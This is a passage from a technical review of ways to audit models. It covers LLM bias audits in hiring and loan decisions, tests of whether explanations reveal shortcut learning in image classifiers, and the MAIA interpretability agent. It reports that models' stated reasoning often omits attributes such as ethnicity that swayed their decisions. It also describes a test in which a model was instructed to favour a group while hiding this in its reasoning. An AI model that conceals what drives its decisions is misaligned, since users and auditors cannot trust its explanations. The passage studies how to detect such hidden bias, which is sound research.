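| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Error-free English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

A dash does not always mean that there was no effect, since models may have cited the attribute openly.

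No gender effect in the list favoured men, and no race, ethnicity or religion effect favoured the majority group. Karvonen and Marks had found biases in the same directions on the same résumés, using attributes they chose by hand, which is some evidence that the automated method works. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

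An audit limited to age, race and gender would have missed the biases in the last three rows. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. Both Gemma models were more likely to approve a loan when the applicant wrote formally, even when income, credit score and debts were the same. A lender might well want to know this, since writing style can vary with education or country of origin.

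These newer findings did not fully carry over to other tasks. Formal writing had no significant effect in hiring. Good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points in one test, but the model mentioned it in its reasoning 79% of the time, so it didn't count as an unverbalized bias.

The researchers also tested whether the preference for Spanish extended to other languages. On 200 pairs per language, Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models. French changed them by −0.5 to 2.0 points and German by −2.5 to 1.0, while Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. The researchers think an ethnic or cultural association is the most likely explanation. But none of these effects passed the corrected threshold, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model that showed the original preference.

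### When the stated reasons omit the attribute

In one pair of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model reasoned that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved him. Across all the flipped pairs for this attribute, the model cited ethnicity in its reasoning only 1.7% of the time.

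The filter for stated reasons counts an attribute as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the model favours one group anyway, the filter can remove that bias from the list. Of 30 attributes reported for at least one other model, 27 were not reported for Grok, 10 because it mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not significant. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes too much for Grok, so Grok's short list doesn't show that it is less biased.

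The filter also removes the largest effects. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points in one test, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. Both appeared in the reasoning every time the decision flipped. An auditor who wants to find everything that influences decisions, not only what the reasoning omits, needs the unfiltered results.

The omissions are harder to interpret because language models can give different answers to the same input, and Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer for each version of an application. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by having two newer OpenAI models each score the same 572 CVs seven times. A typical run dropped about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Changing a candidate's gender, ethnicity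 or origin removed 24.5 to 50% of shortlisted candidates for Luna and 3.7 to 14.8% for Sol, so the edits often removed no larger a share of candidates than a rerun did. Demographics had no significant effect on either model's average scores or ranks, though Ul Haq and colleagues warn that the instability could hide one.

Random flips are not a serious problem for McNemar's test, because they go both ways about equally often and mostly make a real effect harder to detect. They are a bigger problem for the check on stated reasons. In the religion example, as many as 131 flips in each direction could be random, with only the remaining 93 due to religion. Even if the model had cited religion in all 93, that would be only 26% of the 355 flips, below the 30% limit. The actual figure was 12.4%, so the model may have disclosed the influence of religion more often than that figure suggests. For ethnicity,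 the figure was 1.7%, which is so low that random flips are unlikely to explain it. Collecting several answers to each version would help separate random flips from real ones.

### Flawed edits and missed attributes

Some attributes are almost impossible to change on their own. A longer résumé, for example, usually contains more accomplishments. When the editing model replaced an elite university with a community college, it often also replaced a bachelor's degree with an associate degree. Arcuschin and colleagues use the quality check to address this problem. It removed 42% of the attributes it examined overall and 65% of those for hiring. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs on a five-point scale and came within one point of the model's rating in 80% of cases.

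But an attribute passes even if a quarter of its pairs are flawed. Suppose the flawed pairs also add a qualification that raises approvals by 15 points. The average over all pairs would rise by 3.75 points, slightly more than the average bias in the study, even if the attribute had no effect. The paper's example of formal writing has this kind of flaw. In the casual version, the applicant wants a loan for a nice vacation, while the formal version says the vacation is also for the applicant's family.

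The researchers reply that a bias found across thousands of applications, several tasks and models from different companies is unlikely to come only from flawed edits. This argument is convincing for gender and race, where the edits often change only a name or a pronoun. It is weaker for Spanish and formal writing, which they reported for only one task each. They also rewrote the edits for nine attributes three times and found that no effect changed direction. That rules out chance wording as the cause, but not a flaw that the editing model introduces every time.

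The audit also cannot test an attribute that o3 does not propose. If 1% of applicants mention a disability, a random sample of 30 applications has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Clustering should make the sample more varied, but it can still miss a rare attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding proposals from human experts or refining the list of attributes over several rounds.

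To check whether the audit could detect a known bias, researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain attribute and not to reveal this in its reasoning. The audit found 34 of the 40 biases and identified the direction correctly each time. It missed the other six because the checker classified the reasoning as citing the attribute. When the model was instructed to be open about its preference, the audit correctly excluded all 40 cases.

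This is a good test of the later steps, but an easy one, because the instructions told the model to always approve one group and always reject the other, a far larger effect than 3 or 4 points. The attributes also came from the audit's own list, so the test could not show whether o3 would have thought of them.

With real biases, the results varied between runs. In five runs of the loan audit on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found a gender bias every time, biases towards good English and formal writing four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities twice. An auditor who ran the audit once could easily have missed the ethnicity bias. No two runs found opposite biases.

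An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect. The repeated edits covered four attributes that the audit had reported as biases and five that it had not. On Gemma 3 12B, the reported attributes changed interview rates by 1.6 points on average, and the unreported ones by 2.0. Adding basic office software skills had about the same effect as adding Spanish.

### The number and size of the effects

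The figure of 52 biases includes many overlapping versions of the same bias. Claude Sonnet 4 has four entries for gender in hiring because o3 proposed several ways to signal gender, such as names, pronouns and job titles. The numbers of models in the table add up to 31, which is a better count of separate findings. Arcuschin and colleagues kept the overlapping versions because they may capture slightly different aspects of a bias. When these versions agree, a flaw in one set of edits is less likely to explain the result. But each extra version adds a test to the Bonferroni correction, which makes other biases harder to detect.

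The effects are small, and the reported margins of error are wide. For 17 of the 52, the 95% interval includes zero, which seems to contradict the very strong results from McNemar's test. This happens because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. For the religion effect, the reported interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation with the illustrative counts gives about 2.2 to 5.2. The evidence that these effects exist is therefore stronger than the reported intervals indicate.

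The estimates of the biases' size deserve more caution, because they are more likely to be too high than too low. Chance pushes some estimates up and others down, and those it pushes up are more likely to pass the audit's strict thresholds. By Arcuschin and colleagues' own calculation, the design reliably detects only effects of about 4 to 5 points at typical sample sizes, but half of the reported effects were 3.1 points or less. The researchers describe their estimates as lower bounds because the thresholds exclude borderline cases, but this exclusion only means that the models probably have more biases than the audit found. Measuring the same biases on new applications would give fairer estimates of their size.

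Small effects can still matter. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a shift of 3 percentage points amounts to about 30 decisions in every 1,000, and that a widely used model may make many decisions.

### Artificial applications and unknown causes

Effects measured on artificial applications may not hold for real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real mortgage applications and changed only the signals of race. Several generations of language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially on riskier loans. Arcuschin and colleagues found the opposite bias for loans. The two studies also differ in ways other than the realism of their applications, so realism may not explain the disagreement. Still, the mortgage result is evidence against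 assuming that language models favour minority applicants for credit in general.

Small changes to the prompt can change the size of the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 2 points with a simple prompt and by 11 points when the prompt included details about the company. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description, for a software engineer, and say they can't tell whether the preference for women would hold for other occupations. A company auditing its own system would need to use its own prompts and a sample of the applications it receives.

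As with the invented loan model, measuring these effects doesn't reveal their internal cause. On the cause, Arcuschin and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who reduced race and gender bias in hiring by changing the model's internal activations. That is evidence about race and gender in the models they changed, but it doesn't explain why the Gemma models prefer formal writing.

Looking inside a model can also reveal influences that a demographic audit would not test. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, but steering the models' internal representations of a candidate's adaptability and collaboration significantly changed how likely the models were to hire the candidate.

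## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut the inspector does not know about

An audit like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues tests only the attributes that a person or a language model has proposed. An inspector could instead look at explanations of individual decisions and hope to notice something odd. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) mention two well-known shortcuts in image classifiers. One model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

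In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help an inspector who doesn't know what to look for, and found that they mostly don't. The result is several years old, but the design is still useful because the researchers built the shortcuts themselves and knew the right answer for every model.

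### Training models to rely on a shortcut

The experiments used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task, the training images of one class were altered with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, so that a model could recognise the class from the alteration alone.

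To check that a model did this, they calculated a spurious score. They took images without the tag that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the tag, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. If the tag makes a model label 900 out of 1,000 such X-rays "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They classified models that scored above 0.85 as spurious, and models that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three alterations as normal.

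The spurious score is a population-level measurement, since it compares the same images with and without an attribute such as the tag. An inspector who already suspects the tag can calculate the score without an explanation, so explanations would be most useful to an inspector who doesn't suspect it.

### Heatmaps, concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation. One of them, input attribution, produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter to a decision. The simplest version, the gradient, measures how much the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

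TCAV, a version of concept activation, starts with a concept that the inspector supplies as a set of example images. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's activations on these images from its activations on others, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then measures how sensitive a class's score is to movement in that direction. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist.

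Training-example ranking estimates how much the model's error on one test image would change if a given training image were given more weight in training. If the training images that rank highest for a tagged test image are mostly tagged too, the inspector has a reason to be suspicious. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

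### Known shortcuts, false alarms and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

For known shortcuts, they compared the spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays, so an inspector looking at a tagged image would probably see the tag highlighted. For blurred backgrounds, the scores on all three tasks were only 0.13 to 0.35. However, another table in the appendix lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with blur on the hand X-rays, so the failure on blur is less certain than the main text suggests.

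To measure false alarms, they gave tagged images to normal models, which ignore the tag, and compared those heatmaps with the same ideal. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog task, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the spurious one, so an inspector relying on these heatmaps would have been slightly more suspicious of the normal model.

For unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the inspector has only untagged images, and compared the spurious model's heatmaps with a normal model's heatmaps of the same images. High similarity means there is little to notice. Guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, and the other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42. They count all four methods as failures, though by their own scale the low scores mean the heatmaps looked quite different. Two normal models trained separately might differ just as much,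 so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the tag. The difference would also be hard to use in practice, because an inspector usually has no normal model for comparison and a heatmap of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

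Training-example ranking worked only if the inspector chose a tagged test image. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image. That share was higher for spurious models, so the check could make an inspector more confident in a worse model.

### A study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

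| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the spurious model 3, while those who saw only its predictions rated it 4. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw ranked training examples were just as hesitant about the normal model as about the spurious one. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group rated the spurious model below the midpoint.

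Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective unless participants are warned. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep a defective model out of a hospital. But the unwarned SmoothGrad and TCAV groups did rate the spurious model lower than the normal one, so they may have noticed something.

Other studies have found that explanations can be less useful than they look. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people which attributes of artificial images influenced a model. People who only compared images with the model's predictions did better than people who used concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction, worked about as well as the simple comparison and better for some attributes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)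 describes a study with 1,150 participants that used uninformative heatmaps as a control. These heatmaps made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than having no explanation.

### Marking neurons as core or spurious

A more successful approach uses the neurons that matter most to a class to choose which images a person sees. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made this manageable by replacing a network's last layer with one that uses far fewer neurons. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 20 neurons per class were enough for accurate predictions, whereas the original layer used 2,048.

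Wong and colleagues applied the same idea to a model that detects toxic comments, which other researchers had already retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. They displayed the words that activated the model's most important neurons. For the neurons that indicated a comment was *not* toxic, 43% of these words were identity words, which suggested that the retraining had reversed the bias. To confirm this, they added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, and the model stopped classifying them as toxic. The effect was small in the published examples, whose toxicity scores started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06.

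Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for shortcuts in ImageNet itself. They used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to fool it, because its neurons tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class they ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer, which they call neural features:

importance = average activation on images assigned to the class × weight towards the class

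They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs. For each pair, five online workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. The workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

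The workers marked 160 pairs as spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. The label depends on the class as well as the neuron. In later work by the same group, a neuron that responded to flowers was core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. A perfect description of what activates a neuron therefore wouldn't be enough to decide whether a model should use it.

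Singla and Feizi then added noise to the parts of images that activated these neurons, and tested a standard network that they had not used to find the neurons. On images of drakes (male ducks), its accuracy was 95.4%. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Over all classes, though, noise on spurious and core regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that this leaves unclear whether the spurious cues are harmful.

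### From marked neurons to an accuracy gap

People readily generalise from explanations of single decisions. If a heatmap highlights a hospital watermark on an X-ray, they tend to conclude that the model relies on the watermark in any image that contains it, as *ExSum* (2022) points out. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found a way to measure such a pattern over many images. They extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and of the 5,000 pairs of neurons and classes, workers marked 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. The researchers then used the marked neurons to sort the images in each class:

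spuriosity of image x = average of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the spurious neurons of the class

Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that activation over the class. If a class has two spurious neurons, and an image activates one 2 standard deviations above average and the other 1 above, the image's spuriosity is 1.5. For otters, the highest-ranked images show water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

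The last step needs only a model's predictions:

spurious gap = accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked images − accuracy on the 10 lowest-ranked

If a model recognises nine of the ten highest-ranked otter images and six of the ten lowest-ranked, its accuracy gap is 30 percentage points. Inspecting neurons in one network produces a test for any other classifier with the same classes. Wang and colleagues applied this test to 89 models, and all of them were less accurate on the low-ranked images, typically by 10 to 30 points.

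The method also found a bias that nobody had listed. Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to study whether models rely on gender to predict hair colour. Wang and colleagues trained only a new last layer on their existing network and found important neurons that responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these neurons most and least differed by race, so a model might do worse on people with brown skin and blond hair.

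The gap compares different images, whereas the spurious score compares images that are otherwise identical. An otter on land may also be further from the camera or partly hidden, which would also make it harder to recognise. The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. Models were 54.2 points *less* accurate on the "car wheel" images with the strongest spurious cues, because those images often show a whole car, which belongs to another class.

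Wang and colleagues also found that gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and that the same classes tended to have large gaps in different models (an average correlation of 0.69). They conclude that the training data matters far more than the training method. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the samples are small. With ten images at each end, a single image can change a model's gap for a class by 10 points. All 89 models were also tested on the same images, so a few unusually hard ones could produce similar gaps in many models.

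### Shortcuts that the labels miss

The method found no shortcut in almost two-thirds of ImageNet classes, but Neuhaus and colleagues found several that it had missed, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and plants for koalas. They examined combinations of neurons rather than single ones, choosing combinations that capture how the training images within a class differ from each other. About 15% of the hummingbird images clearly showed a feeder, but the top five neurons for that class responded to similar groups of images, and none isolated the feeder.

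Neuhaus and colleagues also tested for harm more strictly, by searching for real photographs that contained the cue without the object. Four different classifiers labelled feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when bees, which have their own class, were on the feeder. This is strong evidence that the cue alone can trigger the wrong answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that classifiers had got wrong.

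An inspector who looks only at the images that activate a neuron most can miss a shortcut, much as looking only at top activations hid the wider meaning of the "buffer" feature in Gemma 2. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network on pictures of shapes in which squares tended to be on the left. The six pictures with the highest "square" scores were all large squares and showed no sign of the preference for the left. Of six pictures with middling scores, three were other shapes on the left.

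Singla and Feizi say that their method may miss cues that do not occupy a particular part of the image, such as race and gender. The CelebA result shows that the method doesn't always miss them, but a person still had to notice what the faces had in common.

### Why the results differ

In the test for unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues' inspector saw only images without the tag, while Singla and Feizi's workers saw the images that most strongly activated an important neuron, where a visible cue is likely to be most obvious. If a neuron in the hand X-ray model responded to the tag, its top images would probably all have tags, so the inspector wouldn't need to suspect the tag beforehand. The workers also had an easier question. They decided whether a highlighted pattern was part of an object, while Adebayo and colleagues' participants decided whether to recommend a whole model.

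The two results also differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. Adebayo and colleagues knew about every shortcut they had planted, so they could count the misses. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet, so we know the neuron method led to 630 marked pairs but not how many it missed. Testing that method on models with planted tags, stripes and blur would be a fairer comparison. I expect it would do well on the tag and poorly on the blur, which has no distinct object for a worker to point to.

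### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies haven't overturned the main finding, though they test different methods. Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting image models that rely on shortcuts. Corrections based on explanations generally did better than others, but many of the methods needed labels for which images contained the shortcut. An automated tool that groups similar heatmaps to find those images worked poorly when the cues were complex or when few images broke the pattern. Explanations were more useful for repairing a known shortcut than for finding one. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) found that two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, tend to produce after-the-fact justifications of a model's output instead of showing how the model reached it, particularly when the data contains spurious correlations.

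*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for cues without relying on neurons. It uses GPT-4 to propose up to 32 objects that often appear alongside a given object, and an object detector to rank images by each one. The researchers then measured how much the accuracy of models that answer questions about images differed when each cue was present or absent. On one collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Choosing the cue with the largest gap for each object makes the average gap look larger than it would on new images. The method needs no human labels or access to the model's internals, but it can test only cues that GPT-4 proposes and the detector can find. The researchers excluded sunlight, for example, because it is hard to detect.

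In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) combine many explanations before anyone inspects them. They extract the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find recurring concepts for a person to check. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) tests each suspected cue on examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label significantly more often than it does without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further with edited text. Research agents can run this cycle of proposing and testing shortcuts on their own. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes one such agent, which its developers tested on models with injected shortcuts.

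## One research agent given both tasks: MAIA and SAIA

The hiring and loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues follows fixed steps, whereas a research agent chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent of this kind that studies image models. MAIA described single neurons and then, with the same tools but new instructions, looked for biases in a whole classifier. This allows an unusually direct comparison of the two tasks.

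### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, with a small library of Python functions. One function runs a set of images through the vision model being studied and returns a neuron's activation on each, with the responsible region highlighted. Another finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. Others generate an image from a text prompt or edit an existing image.

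GPT-4V writes several hypotheses about the neuron and a program to test them, then revises the hypotheses based on the results and writes another program. Suppose the photographs that activate the neuron most all show bow ties. MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a dog and on a child to test whether the wearer matters, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. If the activation falls and nothing else in the picture has changed, the bow tie was responsible, which the original photographs alone can't establish.

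### Describing neurons in three vision models

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, which learned from photographs without labels; and the image-processing half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text.

The main baseline was MILAN, an automatic method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN also starts from the images that activate a neuron most, but it runs no experiments. It searches for a description with a high value of

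log p(description | images) − log p(description)

The first term rewards a description that fits these images, and the second penalises one that would fit almost any image, such as "object". Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's functions. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

The test of success applies the idea behind text-based scores to generated images. Each neuron had three labels, one each from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that fit it and seven unrelated ones, making 42 prompts per neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from all 42 that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them.

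Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but a label mentions only trains, pictures of dogs may end up in that label's "unrelated" set, and the neuron will fire on them. This works only if at least one competing label mentions dogs.

The table shows the average activation on pictures that fit the label.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
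|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks and about as well as the experts on two. But CLIP-Dissect, which, like MILAN, runs no experiments, nearly matched MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP. It did better than MAIA on the unrelated pictures, where a good label should lead to low activations. The gap in activation between fitting and unrelated pictures was larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA, at 2.23 against 2.17 on ResNet-152 and 1.81 against 1.66 on CLIP. MAIA's experiments therefore gave it a clear advantage over MILAN, but not over CLIP-Dissect on these two networks.

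The averages also hide large differences between layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, the average activation was 7.10 on pictures that fit MAIA's labels and 1.74 on unrelated ones. In the first block, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels predicted almost nothing. The experts did no better in that block, where activations were higher on pictures unrelated to their labels than on pictures that fit them.

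In another test, people read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of real photographs activated it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Depending on the network, they chose correctly 65 to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48 to 66% with MILAN's, and 70 to 85% with the experts'. The experts' descriptions did best on all three networks, and their lead over MAIA's was largest on DINO (81% to 67%).

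### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic ones. Each is an object detector with a text instruction, and its "activation" is the detector's confidence that the concept is present. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

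Human judges saw the correct answer and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of comparisons, MAIA to the experts in 53%, and the experts to MILAN in 83%.

The 53% is best read as a tie. The experts described a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, and ten judges made each comparison. Even if all of the roughly 210 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, far wider than the 0.1 points in the published table. The lead over MILAN is much larger than its margin of error.

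These neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones, because the researchers included only concepts that the detector could reliably find. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic neurons can't imitate real ones that detect edges, or a pattern of spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

### Removing neurons that respond to backgrounds

The first model-level task used Spawrious, a collection of artificial pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear on a particular background, such as snow or a beach. These pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that relies on the background makes mistakes.

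Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small network on these pictures and used sparse regression to pick the 50 most informative neurons in its final layer. Sparse regression predicts the breed from the neurons' activations and pushes most of the weights to zero. MAIA experimented on each neuron and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed on any background. The researchers then trained a new last layer on those 22, using data that still had the misleading backgrounds.

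The table compares this with other ways of choosing neurons. "Balanced data" means a small set of pictures in which breed and background are not linked.

| Neurons kept | Number | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original network) | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Sparse regression, top 50 | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Sparse regression, top 22 | 22 | No | 0.757 |
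| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V's descriptions, no experiments | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Sparse regression, tuned | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Sparse regression, top 22 | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

MAIA raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over the original network, but 4.8 of those points came from cutting 512 neurons to 50. MAIA's 22 neurons did 8 points better than the 22 from sparse regression and 13 points better than a random 22, so the improvement didn't come merely from using fewer neurons. When sparse regression used balanced data, its 22 neurons did 2.8 points better than MAIA's. An auditor who already knows that backgrounds are the problem, and can collect balanced pictures, may not need the agent.

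The row for GPT-4V without experiments uses the same model as MAIA but shows it only the top images. Its accuracy was 14.7 points lower than MAIA's. The lack of experiments may not explain the whole gap, because the question was different too. In the baseline, GPT-4V described each neuron, and the researchers kept every neuron whose description mentioned dogs. This rule would keep a neuron that fires on all four breeds, even though such a neuron doesn't distinguish between them. MAIA was instructed to reject such neurons.

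The instructions also listed the five environments in the pictures and suggested testing "background features". They left out which breed went with which background, but MAIA didn't have to work out that backgrounds might matter. The result is good evidence that an agent can sort neurons once someone has named the type of shortcut. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can find an unknown one, which is the harder problem for an inspector.

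### A search for biases without a score

The second model-level task was closer to discovery. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA treat ResNet-152's output for one ImageNet class as a neuron. MAIA looked for settings in which the output was low even when the object was present, or high for only part of the class. The researchers published examples for selected classes. For some of these, such as flagpoles, MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly.

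The researchers didn't score these findings. They had no list of the classifier's true biases to check them against, and they didn't count how many held up on new photographs. MAIA's neuron descriptions were tested on 300 real neurons and 85 with known answers, but the evidence that it can find biases is a set of plausible examples. This experiment doesn't show that MAIA is bad at finding biases, but we can't tell from it how many MAIA missed or invented, and we can't infer that from how well it describes neurons.

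The lack of a score is more serious because the researchers found that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any real photograph had. It then gave a description specific to that picture, without checking whether something more general would also activate the neuron.

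The prompt may encourage this. It tells MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than the earlier ones, but a low activation on an image that fits the description would disprove the description. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly criticises MAIA and related methods for concentrating on images that strongly activate a neuron. The prompt for finding biases repeats the instruction, which is even less suitable there because half of the task is to look for low outputs.

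To illustrate the problem with small samples, suppose a classifier's score for "bench" varies between ordinary pictures of benches with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the setting has no effect, the difference in score between one indoor picture and one outdoor picture has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a difference of 0.3 would be unremarkable. With 50 pictures of each kind, the difference between the average scores has a standard deviation of 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 would be very strong evidence that the setting affects the score.

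MAIA can also miss a bias because of its tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention that the image generator sometimes failed to draw a flagpole without a flag. If every generated flagpole has a flag, MAIA can't discover that the classifier relies on flags, and will report uniform behaviour. The published result for flagpoles may be correct, but it would look the same if MAIA had missed a bias in this way. The researchers warn that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence".

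### SAIA's check on its own conclusions

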